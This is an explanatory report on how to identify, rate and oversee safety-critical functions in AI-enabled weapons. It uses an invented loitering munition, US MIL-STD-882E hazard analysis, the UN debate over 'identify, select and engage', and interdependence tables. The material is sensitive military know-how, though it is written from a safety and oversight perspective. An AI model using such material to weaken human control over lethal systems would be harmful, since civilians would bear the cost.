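# Critical functions in AI-enabled weapons: how to find them, monitor them and limit them

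## What counts as a critical function in a weapon

A critical function in a weapon is one whose failure could kill or injure the wrong people, or cause a comparable loss. Every modern weapon system performs a series of functions between launch and explosion, and armed forces now use software, some of it built with machine learning, for a growing share of them. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats all use the term "critical functions" for those that need the closest attention, but they mean different things by it.

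An invented weapon, the Sandpiper, makes the chain easier to follow. It is a loitering munition, a small propeller-driven drone with a three-kilogram warhead. It circles over an area until its software finds a target, then dives and explodes. Before launch, the crew draws a search box on a map and loads a target profile, which describes the kind of object to attack, in this case a self-propelled howitzer.

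| Function | What happens in the Sandpiper | A failure that could kill the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Satellite signals and gyroscopes guide it to the search box | Jamming pushes it over a town, where its battery runs out |
| Detect | Camera software marks warm objects on the ground | The software misses people standing beside a vehicle |
| Identify | An image model compares each object with the profile | The model labels a tractor as a howitzer |
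| Select | Software ranks the matches and locks on to one | It locks on to the howitzer parked against a clinic |
| Engage | The drone commits to its dive | The dive continues after the crew has called it off |
| Arm | The fuze unlocks once the dive begins | The fuze unlocks on the launch rail, next to the crew |
| Detonate | An impact sensor fires the warhead | The warhead fails to fire, and a child finds it a week later |

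### The engineer's meaning and the diplomat's

Safety engineers call a function critical if people could die when it fails, runs late or runs when it should not. All seven functions in the table meet that test. The Sandpiper also stores video for training new crews, but this function is not critical because a fault there would not kill anyone. The US military refines the test into graded ratings for software. How critical a function is depends on the rest of the design. If the fuze physically could not unlock outside the search box, a navigation fault would be much less deadly, and the fuze would matter even more.

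Diplomats are concerned with the decision to use force, so in the international talks on autonomous weapons they use "the critical functions" to mean identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A machine that performs all three can attack without a person having chosen the target. These are better called the targeting functions, so that "critical function" can keep the wider meaning engineers give it.

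The difference between the two meanings matters when something fails outside the targeting functions. When the jammed Sandpiper comes down on a house and its warhead explodes, the image model may never have run. When the fuze unlocks on the rail, the crew dies before any search begins. Neither accident involves a targeting error. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, give a reason to expect such accidents: the parts of a weapon depend on one another, so an error in one can cause errors in others, and investigators may struggle to trace the cause because the dependencies are not always direct. They also describe path planning for a robot as generally uncontroversial and the use of facial recognition to find human targets as deeply controversial. That distinction is fair as ethics, but a safety engineer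 would still count path planning as a critical function if the robot carried a warhead.

### Decision support: outside the weapon, inside the decision

Software can also influence who is killed without being part of a weapon. A decision-support system sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and a person then decides whether to strike. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, describes Israel's use of such systems in Gaza in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). Algorithms produce lists of people and buildings, and humans have to weigh each entry against everything else they know. Some observers argue that an order to strike as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible, has weakened this review, so that being on the list becomes reason enough to attack. Much also depends on choices people made long before the strike: which features mark a person as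 a militant, how confident the model must be before it lists someone, and what data are used to estimate how many people are in a building.

Suppose a program at headquarters rates an area free of civilians, and headquarters assigns that area to the Sandpiper's crew as its search box. If the rating is wrong, the drone can still kill families sheltering beside a real howitzer, even when every function aboard works perfectly.

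Under the diplomats' test, the headquarters program is not an autonomous weapon because people decide what to do with its output. Conn and colleagues warn that such a tool may still lead to many more civilian deaths, and that regulators who concentrate on autonomous weapons may overlook it. The United Nations has split the subject in two. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 asked for states' views on military AI with a focus on areas *other than* lethal autonomous weapons, and according to the Lieber Institute article, the 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons did not draw on the replies. The engineer's test is simpler and counts a function as critical if a wrong output can lead to a wrongful death, wherever the computer is located.

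### How the Red Cross came to speak of "critical functions"

The diplomats' usage goes back to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. In March 2014 it brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts to discuss autonomous weapons, which had no agreed definition. For that meeting, the ICRC (2014) defined them as weapons with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. This definition excluded most automation. One speaker noted that autopilots had flown aircraft for many years, while humans kept direct control of target selection and attack in the vast majority of weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a briefing for states that May, also excluded weapons whose critical functions an operator controls remotely.

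The wording varied from the start. The report of the March meeting sometimes shortens the four verbs to "selecting and attacking". In May, as the first talks between states on the subject opened, the ICRC published a statement in which Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, spoke of "identifying and attacking targets". For a while the variation hardly mattered, because the ICRC wanted a broad scope. It held that lessons from weapons already in service could inform the debate about new ones, and the ICRC (2016) pointed out that some of those weapons could select and attack targets with no human intervention. The examples from 2014 include loitering munitions that search for radars and defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets. Most of them attacked objects, in simple surroundings such as the open sea.

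A legal definition needs more precision than that. In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), Hayir objects that the ICRC's wording is vague about what makes a function critical. Hayir proposes judging a function by its relevance to international humanitarian law, the rules that govern armed conflict. This would arguably bring the diplomats' view closer to the engineers', since a navigation fault that carries an attack into a town is also relevant to those rules.

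### The 2025 dispute over "identify"

States negotiate on these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025 the group was discussing a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, that covered weapons that can "select and engage a target, without intervention by a human user". Several delegations were content with the two verbs, but a few insisted on restoring a third, "identify", from earlier drafts.

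*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) recounts that delegations meant different things by "identify". Some took it to mean drawing up the target profile, such as deciding that the weapon attacks howitzers of a certain shape. Others took it to mean recognising an object in the field that fits a profile somebody has already supplied.

The draft joins its verbs with "and", so a weapon must do all of them to count. Let I, S and E be the sets of weapons that identify, select and engage without a human. Then

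I ∩ S ∩ E ⊆ S ∩ E,

which is to say that an extra verb can shrink the set of covered weapons or leave it alone, and can never enlarge it. How far the set shrinks depends on what goes into I. If identifying means recognising, the loss is small, because a weapon that picks one object out of many has nearly always had to recognise it first. (A mine that goes off under any sufficient weight is an awkward case.) The Sandpiper is covered. If identifying means writing the profile, the Sandpiper drops out, because its crew did that before launch. A weapon could then search and kill with nobody watching and escape the definition because a person had once specified what to search for. The ICRC warned that this reading would exclude many autonomous weapons. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University made the same point to the delegates.

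On the last day of the session, the chair offered wording from the ICRC that restored "identify" and explained it in a subparagraph. France was wary of defining the verb because the group had spent years failing to define "lethality". The next draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, includes all three verbs and, beneath them, a clause saying that a weapon does not fall outside the description merely because a human operator set the parameters of the target. The clause resolves the Sandpiper case but does not state what "identify" means. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few observers at an online meeting in January 2026 thought it inadequate. The group adopted its final report, including the agreed characterisation, on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*,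 2026).

### Learned functions

An engineer wrote the rule that unlocks the Sandpiper's fuze when the dive begins and the airspeed passes a certain value. Another engineer can read that rule and look for the conditions under which it goes wrong. To make the Sandpiper recognise a howitzer, developers instead fed labelled pictures to a training program, which adjusted a model's internal numbers until the model's labels mostly agreed with theirs. Identification is therefore a learned function, meaning that a model fitted to data performs it.

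Hayir explains that developers accept this because they cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet and write code for each, and because some tasks that people do by intuition cannot be coded. The resulting calculations are too complex for a person to follow, so people can inspect only the input and the output. The model also works on patterns of pixels, which people rarely notice. A tractor at dusk may match the howitzer pattern for reasons that no inspector would guess, and inspectors will have no faulty line of code to find afterwards.

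Hayir's claim that autonomy is a product of machine learning is too strong. Anti-personnel mines, an example from Conn and colleagues, attack without human involvement or AI. It is also common for a learned function to leave the decision to a person. For example, a model may draw a box around a vehicle on a gunner's screen, but the gunner still decides whether to fire. An analyst therefore has to record how developers built each function and whether it runs without a person.

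### Approving, vetoing and setting the task beforehand

Suppose the Sandpiper comes in three versions. In the first, the crew watches the video and the dive cannot begin until somebody presses a button. In the second, the screen shows the chosen target and the drone dives after a five-second countdown unless the crew cancels. The third and cheapest version has no radio link, so the crew has no further control after setting the search box, the profile and a time limit. Military writers usually describe these humans as in the loop, on the loop, and out of (or off) the loop.

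If someone jams the radio, the version that needs approval cannot attack, but the version with a veto attacks whatever it has locked on to, because its software proceeds unless it receives a veto. The usefulness of a veto also depends on how much time the operator has to use it. The ICRC noted in 2014 that operators of defensive systems that shoot down rockets have a limited period in which to override them.

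The loop labels can mislead because sources define them differently. Wood (2026) reserves "in the loop" for systems in which a human has a direct role in the decision. The 2012 US policy, as discussed at the ICRC's meeting, applied the label to any weapon meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Examples from the meeting include homing munitions that fly to a location and attack whatever tanks they find. By that definition, even the Sandpiper without a radio might count as having a human in the loop. It is safer to state what the person can do, and until when.

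People also disagree about whether someone who only sets the task beforehand controls the weapon. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and the group wanted such control over individual attacks. Wood replies that a person can control a system without watching it, and gives the example of a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. The owner had control of the thermostat throughout but forgot about the colleague. Wood argues that limits on where a weapon operates and what it attacks can likewise make it an extension of the will of the person who launched it.

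The comparison is flawed because a search box can change far more in an hour than an office does. Ireland's delegate raised this at the group's last session, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), saying that the longer a system operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Wood could answer that the crew should set tighter limits on area and time. That may well be right, but whatever enforces those limits then also becomes a critical function.

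A single weapon can combine all these roles. Every version of the Sandpiper navigates by itself, regardless of who approves the dive. Hayir criticizes scales that give a whole weapon one grade, from human-operated to fully autonomous, because the weapon's functions can have different levels of autonomy.

### The order of work

The analyst begins by listing the weapon's functions, including those of any outside software that feeds it. Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a database for this purpose, with an entry for each autonomous capability. Each entry covers the capability's intended uses, programming techniques, known risks, and internal and external components, as well as what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment. They borrow the idea from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through the aircraft's whole history and the people who worked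 on it.

Next the analyst rates each function by how much harm its failure could do and how much of the control lies with software. The analyst then maps dependencies, such as what the Sandpiper's crew needs from the image model before it can sensibly approve a dive, and what the model needs from the crew. With this map, the analyst can trace dangerous interactions, including those in which no part fails. For instance, the crew may approve a dive based on a picture too coarse to show the people beside the howitzer.

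After that, the team chooses controls, which may be a human decision, a built-in limit or a monitor, and then checks that each one works. A team that starts with the controls can easily put an approval button on "engage", the function diplomats have focused on, and overlook the fuze or the computer at headquarters.

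## Rating each function by its possible harm and its autonomy

The US military finds the critical functions of a weapon with a procedure called functional hazard analysis. An analyst lists everything the system does, works out how each function could fail, and rates the worst harm that could follow. If software performs the function, the analyst also rates how much control the software has. The two ratings determine how thoroughly the developer must check the software.

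The rules come from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). Engineers can follow the steps in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the armed services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA). The software ratings are mandatory for any program that uses the standard, but the functional hazard analysis is required only if the contract names it. According to JS-SSA, though, virtually every safety review authority expects one.

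### Listing the functions and their failures

The analyst first breaks the system into parts and lists what each part does. JS-SSA advises against relying on the specification alone, because off-the-shelf components can have functions that nobody asked for. If the Sandpiper's camera came from a commercial supplier, it might have a wireless connection that the weapon's designers never planned to use, which the analyst should also list. JS-SSA also suggests listing things the system must never do, so that designers can block them.

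Next, the analyst considers four ways each function can go wrong: it may not happen, happen badly or only in part, happen out of sequence, or happen at the wrong time. The consequences can differ greatly. If the Sandpiper's fuze never unlocks, the drone hits the ground as a dud, but if the fuze unlocks before launch, it may kill the crew. The analyst rates each failure on the scale below and gives the function the worst of these ratings.

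| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working time | Under $100,000 |

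Any one of these results is enough for the rating, and the standard has a similar scale for environmental damage. The standard covers only "mishaps", which are unintentional, so the analysis includes the death of a farmer on a tractor but not the death of a howitzer crew in a successful attack.

The scale gives its highest rating, catastrophic, to any error that kills at least one person. An error that kills one farmer therefore gets the same rating as one that destroys a crowded clinic. All seven functions in the Sandpiper's chain, from navigation to detonation, are rated catastrophic, so the analyst cannot use severity alone to decide which of them needs the most work.

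### Rating the software's control

For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. They can test ten thousand fuze springs, count the broken ones and estimate how often a spring will fail in service. The standard has six probability levels, from "frequent" down to "eliminated", and the "improbable" level generally means a probability of less than one in a million.

Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is present in every copy and causes damage whenever the right conditions arise. The standard describes estimating the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" and rules out basing the estimate on historical data. Analysts instead use the software control category, which runs from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact). They combine it with severity to get the software criticality index, the number shown in the last four columns of this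 matrix.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can reliably step in before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a separate "control entity" must complete, with several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
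| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The definitions also cover software that only displays information. A warning that an operator must act on immediately belongs in category 2. Information that people use for critical decisions can belong in category 3 if the system has enough independent backups.

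The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the minimum checking the developer has to do, and does not measure risk. A lower number means more checking.

| Index | Required checks | Risk on record if the checks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
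| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

The last column matters because a developer who skips the checks can still deliver the weapon. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal request for someone in authority to accept the risk. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree.

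### Three functions of the Sandpiper

The crew of a Sandpiper without a radio link cannot intervene after launch. To arm the warhead, the drone's flight computer sends an unlock command to the fuze. In one possible design, a small controller inside the fuze has to complete this command, and does so only after two sensors of its own have registered the jolt of launch and the airflow of flight. The drone also records video for training.

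| Function | Worst failure | Severity | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The model labels a tractor as a howitzer, and the driver dies | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 |
| Arm | The flight computer sends the unlock command on the launch rail | Catastrophic | 3 | 2 |
| Record video | The training file is unreadable | Negligible | 5 | 5 |

These ratings depend on how the system is built. The unlock command would get index 1 if there were no controller and sensors, but including them means the controller needs its own rating. The video recorder keeps index 5 only if it cannot interfere with anything else. If it shares a computer with the navigation software, a full disk might freeze both while the drone is over a town. JS-SSA's guide includes a check that safety code is properly separated from other code.

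The image model's rating depends on the version of the drone. In the version with a five-second veto, the crew has some time to step in, which suggests category 2, but the index is still 1. In the version that needs approval, a person has to complete the command, which suggests category 3 and index 2. That rating is open to challenge because category 3 also requires independent backups, and the crew's approval is hardly independent of the model if the crew sees only a blurry picture with the model's own label on it.

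The 2012 standard does not define "control entity", but the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines it as an authorised human or piece of software. A function can therefore reach category 3 without any person taking part.

Decision-support software is harder to categorise. The headquarters program that rates areas free of civilians only supplies information, but its errors can kill, so on a strict reading of the standard it cannot go below category 3. The definition of category 4 refers to "safety-related" information, a term that the standard reserves for marginal and negligible harm. An analyst who overlooks this and chooses category 4 would get index 3 from the matrix, which would excuse the developer from analysing the program's design.

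### Why a learned function breaks the procedure

The Sandpiper's image model has index 1, so its developer must analyse the code. Under JS-SSA, reviewers should check whether the programmer coded the intended function correctly, whether the timing is right, whether any part of the code does something unintended and whether corrupted data could lead to a wrong decision.

This is manageable for the rule that sends the unlock command. A common technique, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a rule can change the result by itself. This rule has two conditions, the dive and the airspeed, so three tests are enough. In one test, both conditions hold and the rule must send the command. In each of the other two, a different condition fails and the rule must not send it.

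The same technique reveals very little about the image model. The code that runs a neural network mostly repeats multiplications and additions, and processing a single picture may run nearly all of it. The same lines run whether the picture shows a tractor or a howitzer. Numbers set in training determine how the model labels each picture, so a reviewer could confirm that every line of code is correct and still not know what the label will be.

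Testing every possible input is also impractical. Even a 10-by-10 image made only of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take roughly 40 trillion years.

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), a US Navy study, concluded that developers would probably be unable to complete the index 1 checks for a learned function. Under the standard, the program would then have to record a high risk and ask someone to accept it, even though nobody would know how large the risk was.

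### Why an accuracy score is not a hazard probability

Unlike ordinary software, a learned function has an accuracy score, the share of test examples it gets right. If the Sandpiper's model labels 90% of test pictures correctly, it would be a serious mistake to conclude that it has a 10% chance of failure and return to the method for hardware.

Suppose the target profile describes rocket launchers, and the search box contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are launchers. The model is right 90% of the time on launchers and 90% of the time on everything else. It flags 9 of the 10 launchers. It also flags 10% of the 990 other objects, which is 99. Of the 108 objects it flags, only 9 are launchers:

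P(launcher | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

So a flag from a model that is "90% accurate" is wrong about 92% of the time. The reason is that other objects are so much more common than launchers that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A program that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same 1,000 objects. The result changes with the surroundings, even though the model stays the same:

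| Launchers among 1,000 objects | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Developers often test on collections with many launchers because they need enough examples to measure how many the model misses. But a collection that is half launchers would make the model's flags look far more reliable than they would be over farmland.

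The probability of a mishap depends not only on the share of wrong flags but also on what happens after a flag and who is nearby. Suppose the drone meets the objects in random order and attacks the first one it flags, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged objects has a person beside it. About 9% of flights would then end in an attack on an object that was not a launcher and had a person beside it. Over an empty desert, the figure might be close to zero.

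Errors also tend to come in groups. If the model mistakes one kind of tractor for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with every tractor of that kind in the district. Treating these errors as independent can badly underestimate the chance of several wrong attacks in one afternoon. For a hazard analysis, an accuracy score is useful mainly as one input, along with the number and mix of objects and the checks that follow.

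### The Navy's delivery robots

Nagy and Sivapragasam chose to make the system depend less on the learned function. A catastrophic function in category 3 has index 2, which does not require code analysis. They recommended category 3 as the goal for all software of this kind, whether or not it uses AI. They acknowledged that this is harder with AI, because the learned function may be the only part of the system that examines the data before a decision.

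To test the existing method, they invented a system in which two identical robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. A machine-learning mission planner chooses the robots and their routes. Two pickup trucks carry the robots part of the way, and the robots walk the rest using satellite navigation. Within a set distance of the recipient, a switch transfers control to an image-recognition network that they call a "seeker", the usual word for the part of a missile that finds its target. The network looks for the recipient's side profile, and its developers train it largely on synthetic pictures with synthetic backgrounds.

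Both packages must arrive at the same moment, so another learned function adjusts each robot's speed and direction. The recipient will not wait for a late robot, which might then hand its package to a stranger. The analysts rated delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic. They even treated theft of a package, normally a security problem, as a safety concern so that they could examine how the network avoids thieves. (Analysts have also drawn up an interdependence table for these robots, recording what human and machine need from each other.)

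Before anyone could apply special checks to AI, the Navy analysts needed a way to decide which functions count. Their "AI Type" test gives a function one point for each of two criteria:

1. Its developers built the algorithm from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, and not from an equation that accurately describes the physics.
2. They built it from a sample that is smaller than the full population of cases.

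One point is enough. For the first criterion, they suggest asking whether another developer could get different statistics under the same conditions. For the second, they ask how large the full population is. If the training data contain every case that will occur, ordinary code can perform the function. The Sandpiper's image model scores at least one point, because no collection of pictures contains every howitzer in every light.

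The test does not depend on labels, so a supplier cannot avoid it by calling a learned function "advanced analytics". But it is broad enough to include a straight line fitted to a few measurements, and perhaps the Sandpiper's arming rule, if an engineer chose the airspeed value from a handful of test flights. It also does not measure how hard a function is to inspect, since a simple statistical formula and a huge neural network can get the same score.

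The study made six recommendations. The first three add columns to the functional hazard analysis, and the others concern the subsystem hazard analysis, a more detailed study of each part:

1. Apply the AI Type test to every function with a safety consequence, and name the exact algorithm. If it is a deep neural network, check that there are enough training data and whether an older, simpler method would do.
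2. Ask whether the function needs AI at all. Splitting the problem into smaller groups of cases might allow ordinary code.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. Record whether a human or conventional technology could check it, and if not, document its weaknesses, its expected success rate and the origin of its training data.
4. Describe the subsystem's hazards in much the same table that analysts use for other software.
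5. Add a "focus" column to the list of checks, and examine how corrupted messages or database queries could affect the algorithm. Ask whether the training data included such corruption.
6. Examine how developers gathered and organised the training data, including whether the data came from one source or several, and whether they match what the system will receive in use.

The third recommendation is the most important for weapons because it requires the developer to justify the absence of a check. It also calls for a success rate, which readers could easily mistake for a hazard probability.

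Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in how the existing analysis identifies safety-significant functions. They concluded that a function's severity, control category and criticality index are the same whether or not it uses AI. This is convincing for severity, because a stranger who receives a hazardous package is in equal danger whether a neural network or a typing error sent the robot to the wrong door.

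It is less clear whether the old definitions of the control categories suit learned functions. Category 2 assumes that the system can detect a fault and alert whoever must respond. A crashed program is easy to detect, but an image model that labels a tractor as a howitzer with high confidence is running normally and may give no sign of the error. An analyst who applies the old definitions to a learned function therefore has to ask what would reveal such an error and whether it would do so in time.

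Developers must still understand a function after it moves to category 3, because index 2 requires an analysis of architecture and design. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy office that funded the study, had asked what such an analysis would mean when the developer has limited understanding of how the network works. The recommendations include questions about data and interfaces, which may help, but they do not resolve this problem. A better category also does not prove that a weapon is safer, since adding a human lowers the risk only if the human can catch the errors.

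The evidence for this is limited. The robots were fictional, and the analysts had finished examining the design but were still building the software when they published. They showed that the forms could accommodate AI, but did not measure whether teams using the new forms found more hazards or had fewer accidents.

### The standard since 2021

Air Force drafters had already begun a different approach in January 2021, when they produced a draft successor to the standard, MIL-STD-882F. Its cover letter described the existing guidance on AI as "woefully lacking". *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) reports that the draft included a separate criticality matrix and criticality index for AI, both unfinished. This approach is in some tension with the Navy finding that the existing ratings carry over. If the Navy analysts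 are right, the effort should go into new checks rather than a new matrix.

As part of the Navy's work on the checks, Nagy had developed fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI by 2022. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task consists of questions for the developer, and the confidence that the user needs determines which tasks apply. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) links the tasks to the documents that a contractor has to deliver, and puts the first nine in an AI development plan. This is practical because a supplier is more likely to do work specified in the contract. Green's account of the tasks includes no results from a real weapon program.

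The standard has changed little. In September 2021, the Pentagon chartered a joint working group, which first had to consider whether a civilian standard could replace it. The group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022 (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). Among other problems, that standard had no mandatory risk matrix and gave too little guidance on who may accept a risk.

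In September 2023 the Pentagon issued a modest amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). It added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programs to consider requirements for reducing that harm. The Pentagon's plan had mentioned features such as calling off a weapon after launch and adjusting the size of its explosion. The edits Hales lists do not change the software matrix or add anything on AI.

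A fuller revision was still not imminent a year later. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could still recommend revising, replacing or cancelling it. If officials chose revision, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then plan 882G.

Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reported that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had started rewriting a software safety regulation to cover AI, including how to determine the level of rigor. The office expected to certify systems up to the point where AI makes decisions that a person can override. Mutuel warned that existing hazard analyses may suit such systems poorly, because soldiers' use of the systems can be so flexible and uncertain.

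The joint software guidance is older than the Navy study. JS-SSA's guide dates from March 2018, and the handbook behind it, the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, dates from 2010. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from a car-industry safety standard, on the grounds that the military standard gives little detail about how to reduce a risk once an analyst has rated it.

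The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* uses the "Department of War" name introduced in 2025, but it still presents 882E as the standard and lists the working group as updating it. In January 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) found that the Pentagon's page on "AI assurance" contained only the words "coming soon". However, the department's test office had recently updated a manual to include tracking the safety and unexpected behaviour of AI-enabled systems, which it described as a "major shift".

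## Mapping where humans and machines depend on each other

A software control category records whether a person can step in before an accident, but not what that person would need to see, know and be able to do. A crew may have an approval button and still lack all of these. Interdependence analysis is a way to identify such requirements. The analyst breaks the mission into small tasks, rates how well the human and the machine can each perform them, and works out what each needs from the other.

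The method comes from robotics. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a tool for building robots that work with people. Coactive design starts with the tasks that a person and a machine have to do together. Johnson and colleagues argued that designers ignore these when they assign each task to one or the other, as they usually do. In 2021 Bruce Nagy, whose work for the Navy produced the AI Type test, and Scot Miller, a retired Navy captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, applied the method to weapon safety.

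### Capacity and dependence

Johnson and colleagues define "capacity" as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to perform an activity competently alone. A robot with the knowledge to fetch a soda still lacks the capacity to do so if its battery is too low. A person or machine that lacks the capacity for an activity is dependent, and interdependence is the set of relationships that people and machines use to manage such dependencies.

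Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the job cannot go ahead without help. For example, the Sandpiper's crew cannot see into the search box without the drone's camera. Others are "soft", meaning help is useful but not essential, such as a warning about smoke before the drone crosses the area.

Meeting one need often creates another. A blind person who gets a guide dog for navigation then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an approval button for the Sandpiper drone requires a radio link, and the link requires a rule for what the drone does when the link fails.

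### Filling in the table

The analyst lists the tasks and subtasks, and beside each one the capacities it requires. The next columns name a performer, who does the main work, and one or more supporters. The analyst then repeats these columns with the roles exchanged, because a drone that steers with the crew's help has different needs from a crew that steers with the drone's help. The analyst also colours each cell, using colours that have different meanings for performers and supporters.

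| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it alone, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help, or the task fails |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Part of a table for the Sandpiper that needs approval might look like this:

| Capacity | Drone performs | Crew supports | Reason |
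|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | Yellow | Yellow | Jamming can mislead the drone, but the crew can compare the video with a map |
| Recognise a howitzer | Yellow | Yellow | The model makes mistakes, and the crew can catch some of them |
| Notice people near the target | Orange | Orange | The camera picks up warm objects, but the software cannot tell a person from an engine |
| Stay stable in the dive | Green | Red | Nobody can steer quickly enough over a radio link |
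| Keep the fuze locked before launch | Yellow | Red | The fuze has no outside indicator |

The fuze is a single point of failure because it is not completely reliable and the crew cannot see into it or help. A small window showing whether the fuze is locked would let the crew refuse to launch, which would turn the crew's cell yellow.

The row about people near the target shows a hard dependency on the crew. In the cheaper version with no radio link, the crew's cell in that row turns red, so nobody has the full capacity to notice a family beside the howitzer. A list of component failures could easily miss this problem, because every component may be working as designed.

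Where the drone is rated green and the crew red, the function depends entirely on the drone, so developers should put their effort into making the drone reliable.

Two yellows in the table can represent different error rates, because the colours don't show how often the second check catches errors that get past the first. Suppose the model labels 10% of tractors as howitzers. If the crew has a clear picture of its own and misses 20% of those errors, about 2% of tractors would get past both. If the crew sees only a blur with the word "howitzer" on it and misses 90% of the errors, 9% would get past both.

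### Observing, predicting and directing

Once the analyst has decided which kinds of support the design should allow, the next step is to specify what makes them possible. Johnson and colleagues group these requirements under three headings:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
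- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

A robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong illustrates this. When the robot could not tell whether it could drive over an obstacle, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The picture made the obstacle observable, the answer directed the robot, and the person could predict that the robot would ask before going on. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided on its own.

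That default is reasonable for a robot among rocks, but on an armed drone it would mean treating an operator's silence as permission. The arrangement also depends on the machine detecting its own uncertainty, and an image model that was wrong with high confidence would never trigger a request to the operator.

The aim is enough observability, predictability and directability for the chosen kind of support, and too much information on the screen can undermine it. For the Sandpiper's approval, the requirements would include a picture sharp enough to show people, time to study it, and a way to reject the target without ending the whole flight.

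### The robotics contest

The best-known trial of coactive design took place in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries each operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, attach a hose to a spigot, and drive a car. Johnson and colleagues, whose team used interdependence tables, completed 52 of 60 tasks, while the runner-up completed 39.

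The tables influenced where the team spent its nine months of preparation. With half a second of delay, an operator could do little to keep the robot balanced, so the team worked hard on the walking software. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not try to automate that task.

The table for picking up the hose had a row for verifying the grasp, which the robot could not do. The team mistakenly automated the grasp anyway by recording a successful one and replaying it, which left the operator unable to check it. After many failures, the team let the operator watch the script step by step, but the operator still could not correct anything. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the contest, 8 of 50 such scripts failed at the hose task, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

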